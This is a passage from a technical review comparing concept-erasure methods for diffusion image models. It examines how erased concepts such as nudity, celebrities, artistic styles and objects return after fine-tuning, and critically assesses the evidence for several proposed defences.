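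The differences are also small in absolute terms. Every score is a multiple of 1/142, which suggests 142 test images, so 4.2% would be six of them. With a stronger setting of ESD-U, nudity rose by the equivalent of four images both with and without the defence.

The defense only partly protected against the intended threat. After 300 steps of training on images of nude women, the defended ESD-U model produced nudity for 38% of prompts, compared with 54% for the undefended one. The degradation of related concepts was also partial. With a UCE-based model, images generated for the prompt "woman" had no human features after the first step of such training, but they began to improve within twelve steps.

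In Li and colleagues' test, the rate of flagged images with Meta-Unlearning reached 11.3% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, worse than ResAlign but better than plain ESD. Li and colleagues found that Meta-Unlearning took about 12 hours to train, while Aladawi and colleagues report about two hours.

### Projecting the gradient

In April 2026, Aladawi and colleagues adapted Projected Gradient Unlearning, a method from image classification, for use on models from which another method has already erased a concept. This extra step takes about six minutes.

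The developer first picks "retain concepts" that look like the erased one, such as ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs for a golf ball. The erased model then processes prompts for these concepts while the algorithm records the inputs $r$ to each layer. The algorithm finds the main directions of activity in these inputs, keeping enough to account for a chosen share of the total, such as 70%. A matrix $P$ projects onto those directions.

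Next comes the hardening, 100 further training steps. For a model erased with ESD, these steps use ESD's own loss. Before each step, the algorithm replaces a layer's gradient $G$ with

$$G - GP$$

so the update $\Delta W$ has no effect on inputs in the retained directions, and $(W + \Delta W)r = Wr$.

This equation guarantees that hardening does not change the retained concepts. It does not support Aladawi and colleagues' much stronger claim that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, because the projection applies only during the 100 hardening steps and later fine-tuning uses ordinary gradients.

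A weaker argument is that training on the user's pictures cannot reverse the changes made by hardening if those pictures produce inputs only along the retained directions, because a linear layer's gradient is built from the inputs it receives. The concept can still return, however. Suppose that a layer has two inputs, that the retained concepts produce $(1, 0)$, and that a golf ball produces $(1, 1)$. Hardening can alter only the second weight, and lowers it by 1. If the user's training then raises the first weight by 1, the response to a golf ball returns to its original value, even though the second weight stays lowered. This kind of overlap should be expected because the retained concepts are chosen to resemble the golf ball.

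The experiments used ten rounds of fine-tuning, with checkpoints numbered 0 to 9. The table shows the checkpoint at which the concept returned and, in brackets, the highest classifier rate where the paper gives one. Aladawi and colleagues also tested Meta-Unlearning on the ESD-U models.

| Erased model | No defence | Projected Gradient Unlearning | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD-U | 6 (71.4%) | never (28.6%) | 7 (35.2%) |
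| Golf ball, ESD-U | 1 (75.0%) | 4 (40.0%) | never (22.5%) |
| Golf ball, ESD-X | 4 (55.0%) | 4 | not tested |

The drop for Van Gogh is large, but "never" depends on the 30% threshold, which the hardened model fell just short of. The delay for the golf ball is real but modest.

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the failure on ESD-X to its design, which breaks the link from text to image but leaves the visual knowledge in place. But ESD-X kept Van Gogh's style from returning even without a defence, so the design cannot be the whole reason. They also suggest that projection suits styles, which are spread across many layers, while Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but this is a guess because they tested only one style and one object.

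Hardening an ESD model adds 100 erasure steps to ESD's usual 1,000. The paper reports no control run of those 100 steps without projection, and the smallest projection share it tested was 30%, so it is unknown how much protection the extra steps would give by themselves. There is indirect evidence that the projection contributes something. For the golf ball, a larger share delayed the return from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 4, although it leaves less of the gradient for extra erasure. The choice of retain concepts also mattered, as the golf ball returned at checkpoint 2 when other sports balls were used instead of pearls and eggs.

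For models erased with UCE, the hardening trains only on the retain concepts with the ordinary loss, so it contains no erasure signal. It is in effect a small amount of harmless fine-tuning with part of the gradient removed. The peak rate for Van Gogh still fell from 24% to 14%, which the geometric argument does not obviously explain.

### Memorising a replacement

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that erased concepts can return because most erasure methods don't leave the model at a low point of the ordinary training loss. Any later training therefore starts to move the weights, possibly back to where they were before erasure. Their defence, DiMUM, pairs prompts for the erased concept with pictures of something else, such as "Van Gogh style" with abstract paintings, and trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary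 loss. It also trains on correctly labelled pictures of everything the model should keep.

The team tested DiMUM on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to generate images in 50 artistic styles. After erasing Van Gogh's style, they trained the model on images in other styles for up to 10,000 steps. The table gives the highest percentage, at any point during this later training, of generated images for which Van Gogh was among a classifier's top three predictions.

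| Erasure steps | ESD | SalUn | SHS | DiMUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 78 | 60 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 39 | 35 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 91 | 9 | 12 | 1 |

DiMUM's erasure survived fine-tuning best at every erasure length, but longer erasure also made SalUn and SHS far more durable. That makes the missing control for Projected Gradient Unlearning more important. DiMUM's images were also noticeably worse after 5,000 steps of erasure than after 2,000, with FID rising from 40.9 to 48.1.

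Yuan and colleagues attribute the weakness of older methods to losses that never converge. This explanation fits methods that maximise the loss on the concept, because that loss has no upper limit. It fits ESD less well, because ESD trains toward a fixed target from a frozen model. A more defensible explanation for ESD is that the weights that minimise its loss do not also minimise the ordinary loss.

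DiMUM's erasure was less durable in a small model trained on CIFAR-10. After 20,000 erasure steps and further training on the retained pictures, up to 25% of images for the prompt "cat" showed cats again. When the further training used new pictures of the same kinds of object, the peak was 20%. If the model had reached a minimum of its loss on the retained pictures, training on them should have changed it least. It may not have reached that minimum yet, since doubling the erasure steps brought the rate below 6%.

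### Erasing again afterwards

A developer could also accept the damage from fine-tuning and repeat the erasure afterwards. In a small test by Alam and colleagues, this recovered 86% of the original safety for RECE, and 81% and 60% in two other cases. These figures deserve the same caution as the benchmark's robustness scores.

Repeating a closed-form edit takes seconds or minutes, so a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do it routinely. This approach would not help with a model that strangers download, since they would not know which concepts to erase again.

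### Fine-tuning that the repairs did not anticipate

ResAlign's rate still rises and the hardened golf ball still returns, so anyone who considers some resurgence inevitable can argue that these repairs only slow it down. But the linear argument of Suriyakumar and colleagues depends on defining erasure as a weight of zero. If the developer instead trained the weight to 3.16, the best value in the earlier example for pictures with nothing in the concept's direction, further training on such pictures would not change it. DiMUM aims for a similar state in a real network. Li and colleagues make the separate concession that perfect resistance may be impossible when the new data contains the unwanted content, since the model can learn it again.

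A repair is of limited use if it works only against the kind of fine-tuning simulated during its training. ResAlign has the best evidence of working more widely. Its training simulated runs of at most 30 steps, yet its rate of flagged images stayed low for 500 steps. Li and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning that was simulated and tested each version on four kinds. Two of these, LyCORIS (a family of methods related to LoRA) and SVDiff (which adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices), were new to every version. The table gives the percentage of flagged images.

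| Rehearsed | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 2.8 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| LoRA only | 9.6 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Both | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The protection extended to fine-tuning methods that were not used in training, but a model trained to resist only LoRA was more than three times as vulnerable to full fine-tuning as one trained to resist full fine-tuning. In another set of tests, ResAlign's rate stayed at or below 0.5% after fine-tuning on people's faces, a dog, Pokémon or paintings. Those tests compared ResAlign only with the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an ordinary erasure might also have survived such mild fine-tuning.

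The other three repairs have had less varied tests. Meta-Unlearning simulated only deliberate relearning during training, so its training included none of the harmless datasets, and it gave partial protection. Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM only on images much like those it had trained on, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform with medical scans or cartoons. Projected Gradient Unlearning doesn't simulate any fine-tuning, and its paper reports tests on one style and one object, using one version of Stable Diffusion.

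None of the four appears in the SPQR benchmark's main comparison. The benchmark's full fine-tuning recipe runs for roughly 3,000 to 6,000 steps at ten times the learning rate of Li and colleagues' main test.

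## Which erasure methods resist resurgence

Many developers will use an existing erasure method without these repairs, and existing methods differ greatly in how long their erasures last. The table compares three studies. The celebrity and golf ball columns give detection rates before and after harmless fine-tuning. The celebrity rates come from Suriyakumar and colleagues, who erased 100 celebrities, and the golf ball rates come from *The Illusion of Unlearning*. The last column gives the SPQR robustness scores that Alam and colleagues report after full fine-tuning on COCO photographs. Those scores are useful only for ranking, because the published values don't match the benchmark's formula. SPM erases concepts by adding small adapters to the network, and STEREO does so by training against adversarial prompts.

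| Method | 100 celebrities | Golf ball | SPQR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | | | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.942 |
| Receler | | 0.00 → 0.04 | |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.657 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | | 0.726 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.00 → 0.46 | 0.726 |
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.684 |
| SPM | | 0.29 → 0.53 | 0.684 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | | 0.477 |
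| STEREO | | | 0.383 |
| AdvUnlearn | | | 0.159 |
| FMN | | | 0.149 |

Because the methods start from different rates, it helps to calculate how much of each erasure the fine-tuning undid. If $r$ is the detection rate,

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

For celebrities, UCE lost 0.3% of its erasure, MACE 37%, EraseDiff 70% and ESD 95%, taking 0.99 as the original model's rate. For the golf ball, Receler lost 4%, UCE 10%, MACE 15% and ESD 55%. UCE, MACE and ESD rank in the same order in both studies. The use of full fine-tuning instead of LoRA does not explain UCE's lead, because Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they applied LoRA after UCE.

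RECE, which repeats UCE's edit several times, ranks first on SPQR, but neither of the other two studies tested it. AdvUnlearn scores poorly on SPQR and also declined steeply in Li and colleagues' tests.

The studies disagree about EraseDiff and SalUn. Both methods rank above MACE in SPQR, which tests unsafe content. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased unsafe content, EraseDiff's score rose from 0.317 to 0.876 after fine-tuning, while MACE's rose only from 0.275 to 0.319. The two teams used different prompts, detectors and training images, any of which could explain the disagreement.

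SPQR's rankings depend on the test prompts. Its main ranking, which uses prompts from the ViSU collection, puts RECE first and UCE second. When Alam and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on I2P prompts, RECE stayed first, but UCE fell behind MACE and STEREO. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, UCE scored 0.384 and ESD 0.020, while RECE and MACE stayed near 0.73. UCE's second place is therefore much less secure than RECE's first.

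### Erasures that never worked

In the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, UCE's score on unsafe content rose only slightly after fine-tuning, from 0.649 to 0.670. This small rise doesn't show that UCE's erasure is durable, because UCE had erased very little and fine-tuning had little to bring back. The result was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the score rose from 0.652 to 0.715.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) gives independent evidence of this failure. The original model produced unsafe content in 64.7% of its test images, and the UCE model did so in 60.4%. The six other methods tested reduced the rate to between 27% and 44%.

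One likely reason is that UCE edits the response to listed words, and many I2P prompts produce unsafe images without using any of those words. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of edit works better for concepts tied to a name, such as a celebrity, than for abstract ones.

UCE also only partly erased artistic styles. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 31% of images before any fine-tuning (98% for the original model), Picasso's in 51% (98%) and a cartoon style in 50% (76%). The edit removed about two thirds of Van Gogh's style, but fine-tuning then undid a third of that and brought the rate to 53%.

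Concept Ablation (CA), another method in that study, has the same problem as UCE. It left golf balls in 63% of images and Van Gogh's style in 96%. A small change after fine-tuning is a good result only if the rate was low beforehand.

### What human raters saw

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. Because automatic detectors often misjudge unsafe content, human annotators rated the images, one for each of 50 unsafe I2P prompts. In the table, DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and "blocked" means that Stable Diffusion's own safety filter replaced the picture with a black one.

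| Rating | Original | After UCE | UCE, then LoRA | UCE, then DoRA | UCE, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28 | 36 | 31 | 42 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Undecided | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Blocked | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Here UCE did work at first, cutting unsafe images from ten to two. LoRA fine-tuning then raised the number to eleven, one more than the original model produced. The rise after full fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the filter no longer blocked any images, so some of the six additional unsafe images may be ones it would previously have hidden. After LoRA, blocked images fell by only three while unsafe ones rose by nine, so the filter probably explains only part of the increase.

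He and colleagues repeated the test on FLUX, where the filter blocked nothing. The number of unsafe images fell from 11 to 3 after UCE and rose to 7 after fine-tuning. An unedited FLUX model with the same fine-tuning produced 9, so most of UCE's benefit was gone, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Despite these results, He and colleagues recommend UCE for edits that need to last. They base this on a comparison with ReFACT, a method that edits the text encoder to change, for example, whom the model draws as the Prince of Wales. But they tested the two methods on different tasks, UCE on unsafe content and on gender balance in pictures of professions, and ReFACT on appearances and roles. They also write that the appearance and role edits were less sensitive to fine-tuning than the gender edits, which if anything favours ReFACT.

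Researchers also disagree about whether UCE works well on SDXL. He et al. left it out of their SDXL tests because it sometimes produced grey, noisy pictures, while Alam et al. report good image quality.

### Resistant by definition

The double threshold in *The Illusion of Unlearning* hid Receler's failure on nudity, as it had MACE's. The original model's rate for nudity was 0.95 and its CLIP score was 0.32, so the CLIP threshold was 0.30.

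| Method | Nudity rate | Share lost | CLIP score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.24 → 0.73 | 69% | 0.28 → 0.31 | Returned |
| MACE | 0.16 → 0.70 | 68% | 0.22 → 0.23 | Resistant |
| Receler | 0.00 → 0.61 | 64% | 0.23 → 0.28 | Resistant |

All three methods lost about two thirds of their erasure. They differ in CLIP score, but that score measures how well a picture fits its whole prompt. A picture needs a golf ball to score well on "golf ball on snowy terrain", but a picture made from one of the I2P nudity prompts can show a naked person and still score low because the rest of the prompt is wrong. MACE's low score may therefore reflect general damage to the model's ability to follow prompts, which would not stop it from drawing nudity.

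Receler looks less durable when judged by the classifier's rate alone. It resisted resurgence well for golf balls and Van Gogh's style (0% to 13%), less well for dogs (0% to 22%), and poorly for nudity. MACE's durability varies just as much. In the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, MACE's object score fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 0.045 to 0.033, although they describe modest resurgence for MACE in all four tasks.

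### How many concepts, and in which weights

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether the number of erased concepts matters by erasing one, five, ten and 100 celebrities, and one, three and five objects. Only ESD got worse as the number grew. They left out film characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the others.

They do not explain why ESD is the exception. It may get too little training per person, since the standard 1,000 steps allow only ten for each when there are 100 people to erase. If so, more training might help, but it did little for ESD in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

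Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a single celebrity and Iron Man with three versions of ESD to find out which weights matter. The first version trained every weight, the second only the cross-attention layers, and the third everything except those layers. Erasures that included cross-attention resisted resurgence better, and training the remaining weights as well helped only marginally. The celebrity is the better test because Iron Man barely came back after ESD in the main experiment, although the team describes his resurgence as very high.

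The UCE experiments instead varied the layers fine-tuned after erasure. The table gives the detection rate for erased celebrities before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, and after fine-tuning the full network.

| Celebrities erased | Before | Cross-attention only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

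Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE may be robust because its edit is confined to cross-attention. These results can't confirm that explanation because UCE resisted resurgence in every case, so there is no failure to compare with. In the two smaller tasks, the individual runs score 0.000, 0.004 or 0.008, which suggests 250 images per run, so a rate of 0.004 would be a single portrait.

### Two studies of the same two concepts

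In April 2026, Aladawi and colleagues tested undefended models before trying their repair on them. Their set-up closely followed that of *The Illusion of Unlearning*, with the same base model and thresholds. The table gives the classifier's rate before fine-tuning and the highest rate reported afterwards. The round or checkpoint at which the concept returned is in brackets.

| Erased model | Aladawi and colleagues | *The Illusion of Unlearning* |
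|---|---|---|
| Golf ball, ESD-U | about 5% → 75% (1) | 0% → 54% (4) |
| Van Gogh, ESD-U | about 5% → 71% (6) | 8% → 44% (5) |
| Golf ball, ESD-X | about 5% → 55% (4) | not tested |
| Van Gogh, ESD-X | about 5% → 19% (never) | not tested |
| Golf ball, UCE | 80% → 95% (failed) | 1% → 11% (never) |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 11% → 24% (never) | 31% → 53% (failed) |
| Golf ball, Receler | about 5% → 20% (never) | 0% → 4% (never) |
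| Van Gogh, Receler | 0% → 0% (never) | 0% → 13% (never) |

With UCE, George and colleagues erased the golf ball but not Van Gogh, while Aladawi and colleagues got the opposite result. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE's settings or the format of the text embeddings caused their failure with the golf ball. The choice of substitute could matter too. A developer therefore can't assume that a UCE edit will work because someone else's did.

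Receler is the only method that resisted resurgence in all four tests, though by different margins. With ESD-U, both concepts come back in the studies, but at different speeds. Aladawi and colleagues number their checkpoints from 0, so their checkpoint 1 may correspond to two rounds of training, which is still earlier than round 4.

Aladawi and colleagues suggest that the golf ball and Van Gogh differ because the network spreads styles across many layers. Training would then have to reactivate many correlations to bring back a style, but could bring back an object by changing fewer weights.

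Results for other concepts and methods don't support this pattern. After ESD, George and colleagues found that dogs returned at round 2, Van Gogh's style at round 5 and Pikachu at round 8. After SalUn, the pattern reversed, with Van Gogh's style returning at round 1 and the golf ball at round 3. Styles erased with EraseDiff also returned within one or two rounds.

### Why some erasures last

Three explanations have been proposed for these differences, and they are hard to reconcile. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE lasts because its formula maps the erased name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity", whereas MACE suppresses the name through gradient training. This fits the order of UCE, MACE and ESD for celebrities and golf balls, as well as RECE's high rank. It does not explain Receler, which has no closed-form edit but resisted resurgence better than UCE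 on the golf ball. Direct mapping also did not fully protect every name. After UCE, fine-tuning raised the detection rate for Brad Pitt from 4% to 24%, reversing nearly a third of the erasure. The conjecture also does not explain how direct mapping would make erasure last, since ordinary training can change a matrix however its values were first computed.

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference between ESD-U and ESD-X to which weights each method edits. ESD-U changes the weights outside cross-attention, which they say are the ones that standard fine-tuning updates, so later training can reverse the erasure directly. ESD-X changes only cross-attention, where they argue that restoring the link between a word and a picture takes a more specific signal. This explanation fits their results for both concepts, as well as the ESD test by Suriyakumar and colleagues. It is more convincing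 than the idea that more thorough erasure lasts longer, because ESD-U's erasures come back sooner during fine-tuning even though they seem more thorough. When Lu, Kriplani and colleagues searched for erased concepts with the weights frozen, they recovered far less after ESD-U than after ESD-X.

The weak point is the claim about fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates the cross-attention layers as well, and LoRA is often applied to attention layers. Aladawi and colleagues report no measurement of which weights moved most. If they are right, training only cross-attention should be especially hard on edits made there. SPQR allows a rough check:

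| Method | Full fine-tuning | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| SHS | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |

UCE and RECE score lower when only the cross-attention layers are fine-tuned, although that training also makes fewer passes through the data. MACE edits the cross-attention layers too, as UCE and RECE do, but it does not score lower under the same training.

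Alam and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that safety lasts when it is spread over many layers. A LoRA update is small and local, so it can disturb only part of a widely distributed erasure. This fits the LoRA column, where SalUn, SHS and ESD all overtake UCE. But RECE edits the same matrices as UCE and scores 0.980. If this explanation were right, ESD-U should also outlast ESD-X, but Aladawi and colleagues found the opposite. And when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, erased celebrities came back almost completely after SalUn, SHS and ESD but not after UCE.

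Part of the disagreement may be about what "spread" means. Alam and colleagues count UCE among the distributed methods, presumably because it edits every cross-attention layer in the U-Net. Those edits span the whole network but change only one type of layer. They also describe the individual methods loosely. For instance, they credit UCE's success to a contrastive objective, but UCE solves a least-squares problem.

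None of the three explanations covers the text encoder, which may be important for UCE. UCE's edited matrices suppress a concept when they receive the particular embeddings listed in its formula. If later training changes the text encoder, the same word produces a different embedding, and the edit may no longer suppress the concept. When He and colleagues applied LoRA only to the text encoder, the number of unsafe images rose from two to eleven. Alam and colleagues report that their LoRA recipe also trains the text encoder, while their full fine-tuning trains only the U-Net. UCE is one of the few methods that did worse under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. RECE did equally well under both, perhaps because it also erases other embeddings that would bring the concept back.

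This is an inference from experiments designed for other purposes. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one UCE-erased model on the same pictures, training only the text encoder in one copy and only the U-Net in the other.

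## How learning rate, amount of training and choice of data affect resurgence

The developer decides how to erase a concept, but the person who downloads and fine-tunes the model chooses the learning rate, the number of training steps, which weights to train and which images to use. Each of these fine-tuning choices can affect how much of the concept comes back.

### Learning rate

Alam and colleagues fine-tuned a few erased models at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Robustness scores fell smoothly as the rate rose, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. UCE remained stable even at the highest rate. They conclude that the differences between methods come from the erasures themselves, not from one choice of learning rate.

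The paper describes its range of learning rates as one order of magnitude, but the highest rate is 100 times the lowest. It also places the benchmark's main setting, 0.0001, in the middle of the range, when it is the highest rate tested. Someone who fine-tunes at a lower rate should therefore expect less resurgence than the benchmark's main scores suggest.

In the linear model of Suriyakumar and colleagues, a low learning rate delays resurgence but doesn't prevent it, because the rate affects how fast a weight approaches its final value, not what that value is. Ten thousand steps at a rate of 0.00001 bring the weight to the same value as a thousand steps at 0.0001.

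We can't tell from the sweep whether this holds for Stable Diffusion. Alam and colleagues write that they computed the scores after convergence. If so, a low rate did prevent some of the damage. But they also write that they changed nothing else in the protocol, and the protocol fixes the number of passes through the data. A model trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate is unlikely to converge in that many passes.

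A rough calculation suggests that a low learning rate gives little protection in a long run. Optimisers like Adam move each weight by about the learning rate or less at every step, so the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far a weight can move. The step counts for SPQR assume 5,000 pictures, 16 per step, and 10 to 20 passes.

| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Ceiling on movement |
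|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main test | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.002 |
| SPQR, lowest rate | 0.000001 | 3,000–6,000 | 0.003–0.006 |
| SPQR, main setting | 0.0001 | 3,000–6,000 | 0.3–0.6 |

Even at SPQR's lowest learning rate, the ceiling on movement is higher than in Li and colleagues' test, where harmless training more than doubled the rate of flagged images for ESD. The actual movement will be smaller than the ceiling because steps in different directions partly cancel, and they probably cancel more in Li and colleagues' runs, which used one noisy picture per step. Even so, a learning rate of 0.000001 can't be assumed safe without counting the steps.

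Li and colleagues tested a wider range of rates, from 0.000005 to 0.001, but only on ResAlign, their own defence. After LoRA training on DiffusionDB, the share of flagged images ranged from 4.3% to 6.9%, with no clear trend. The highest share came at 0.00001, one of the lowest rates, but it may be a mix-up, because 6.9% is also their main result for full fine-tuning at that rate. After training on DreamBench++, the share stayed at or below 0.4% for every fixed rate except 0.001, where it reached 1.8%. These results are weak evidence about how learning rate affects ordinary erasures, because ResAlign's training had simulated fine-tuning at rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

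The choice of optimiser made a larger difference. After training on DiffusionDB, ResAlign's model produced flagged images 6.9% of the time with Adam, 4.8% with AdamW and 1.2% with SGD. SGD doesn't rescale small gradients as Adam does, so at the same learning rate it usually changes the weights much less. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser.

A low learning rate is also useless if the model fails to learn what the user wanted. None of these experiments compared different rates at the same level of learning on the new task. A fair test would train at each rate until the model drew the new subject equally well, then test whether the erased concept had returned. In the existing experiments, low rates may have reduced resurgence simply because the model learned less.

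Some of Li and colleagues' results show that a model can learn a new task with little resurgence. They trained models on pictures of Pokémon using LoRA, then measured how closely the generated images matched the training pictures, using similarity scores from an image network called DINO. ResAlign's model scored 0.433 and the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.455, so the defended model had learned the new subject almost as well. It produced flagged images only 0.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the unaltered model.

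### How little training is enough

Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, then varied the amount of further training. Resurgence grew with both the number of steps and the number of pictures. It reached 12% after 20 steps on their usual 250 pictures of other celebrities, and 16% after the full 1,000 steps on 50 pictures.

For comparison, 1,000 steps raised the detection rate from 4% to 39% when the team erased 100 celebrities with MACE. If the two tests are comparable, the first 20 steps, or 2% of the training, caused between a quarter and a third of the increase. Twenty steps is very little training in which to learn anything new, so this fits the view that the faces were still in the model.

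Other methods also failed early in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tracked the rate of flagged images over 500 steps and found that it rose quickly for the existing methods and then fluctuated. Aladawi and colleagues report that a golf ball erased with ESD-U came back after fine-tuning on only 50 images, although the numbering in their figures implies 100. Either number is within the range a hobbyist would use to teach a model a new subject.

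### More training does not always mean more resurgence

*The Illusion of Unlearning* describes a gradual increase in resurgence over ten rounds of fine-tuning, consistent across methods, but its results are less regular than that. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased concept.

| Erased concept and method | Before | After 4 rounds | After 7 | After 10 |
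|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Receler | 0 | 53 | 58 | 61 |
| Golf ball, UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Golf ball, MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Golf ball, SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| Picasso's style, EraseDiff | 19 | 71 | 72 | 53 |
| Brad Pitt, MACE | 4 | 7 | 10 | 33 |
| Dog, MACE | 28 | 21 | 17 | 49 |

Nudity came back almost at once, and the last six rounds added little. Picasso's style came back and then partly faded. The dog is the most worrying case for a developer, because the erasure seemed to get stronger for seven rounds before the rate nearly tripled. Anyone who had tested the model at round 7 would have concluded that fine-tuning strengthened the erasure.

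With test sets of about 100 images, a difference of a few points is not meaningful, but the fall for Picasso and the late rise for the dog are too large to dismiss as noise.

The rounds also differ in what the pictures show, which makes the table hard to interpret. If the order of the published list is right, the golf ball sequence moves from golf scenes to other ball sports and ends with Frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards. In the last three rounds, the rate rose by one point for UCE and not at all for MACE. Both were still at 15% or below, so they had room to rise, and the simplest reading is that pictures of yoga mats and pianos do little to restore the concept of a golf ball. The results for Brad Pitt and the dog suggest the opposite. Most of their return came in the last three rounds, when the new pictures should have had the least in common with the erased concept.

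To separate the effect of similarity from that of the amount of training, the team also trained a separate fresh copy of the erased model on each of the ten concepts. They counted how many passes through the pictures it took for the erased concept to reach the CLIP threshold, stopping at 91. With 50 pictures per concept, 91 passes is 4,550 picture views, slightly more than the 4,000 in the entire ten-round sequence. If training on a concept doesn't bring the golf ball back by then, too little training is unlikely to be the reason.

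This design suits the purpose much better than the sequence. Its weakness is that it relies only on the CLIP score, which missed the return of nudity after MACE. From all their experiments, the team concludes that erased concepts come back "even with general or unrelated prompts".

### LoRA, its rank and full fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune with LoRA because it takes little compute, and Alam and colleagues describe it as the mildest of their three recipes. It was the mildest for six of the eleven methods they tested. RECE scored the same under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, and the other four methods did worse under LoRA. The table gives robustness scores for those four and for the two methods that LoRA harmed least. As before, the scores are useful only for ranking.

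| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.923 |
| SHS | 0.477 | 0.960 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.571 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.146 |

The LoRA recipe is also much shorter than the full one, and for STEREO and SHS this may be the whole reason for the better score. For UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn, the difference in length makes the result more striking, because LoRA did more damage with a fraction of the training. (The gap for FMN is too small to mean anything.)

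Alam and colleagues also varied the rank.

| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 |

Every method lost robustness as the rank went up, on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. LoRA multiplies its addition to the weights by a constant, alpha, divided by the rank, but this multiplier doesn't explain the trend. Alam and colleagues give an alpha of 16 for rank 8 and no values for the other ranks. If they kept alpha at 16, the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16, so the higher rank did more damage despite a smaller multiplier. If they raised alpha in proportion to the rank, the multiplier was the same at every rank.

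Low-rank fine-tuning can still restore an erased concept when the training pictures show it. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) deliberately fine-tuned six erased models to try to restore Van Gogh's style, using LoRA at rank 4 and 2,000 Van Gogh-style pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each model trained for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it saw at most 100 of the pictures. Afterward, the erasure rate, which falls as a detector finds the style more often, was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. For CeFlune, the method the paper proposes, it fell from 99% to 0%. Only AdvUnlearn's rate stayed high, at 72.5%.

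This helps to interpret a result from Suriyakumar and colleagues, who found no resurgence when they applied LoRA after UCE. LoRA can clearly undo a UCE edit, but it seems that fitting the pictures of other celebrities did not require undoing it.

It is harder to explain why UCE did worse under LoRA than under full fine-tuning in the SPQR benchmark. One possible reason is that the two teams erased different things, and a celebrity's name is a much narrower target than unsafe content. Another is that the text encoder changed, but this is less certain because the modules that Alam and colleagues list as trained by LoRA all have names that belong to the U-Net's attention layers in the standard software. If the list is complete, the text encoder never changed, and the damage to UCE must have come from changes to the U-Net.

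### Who made the pictures

People normally fine-tune a model on photographs or drawings from outside sources, but researchers often generate the pictures with a model. Pictures from the original, unerased model may carry information about that model's weights, even if they show only an unrelated subject such as trout.

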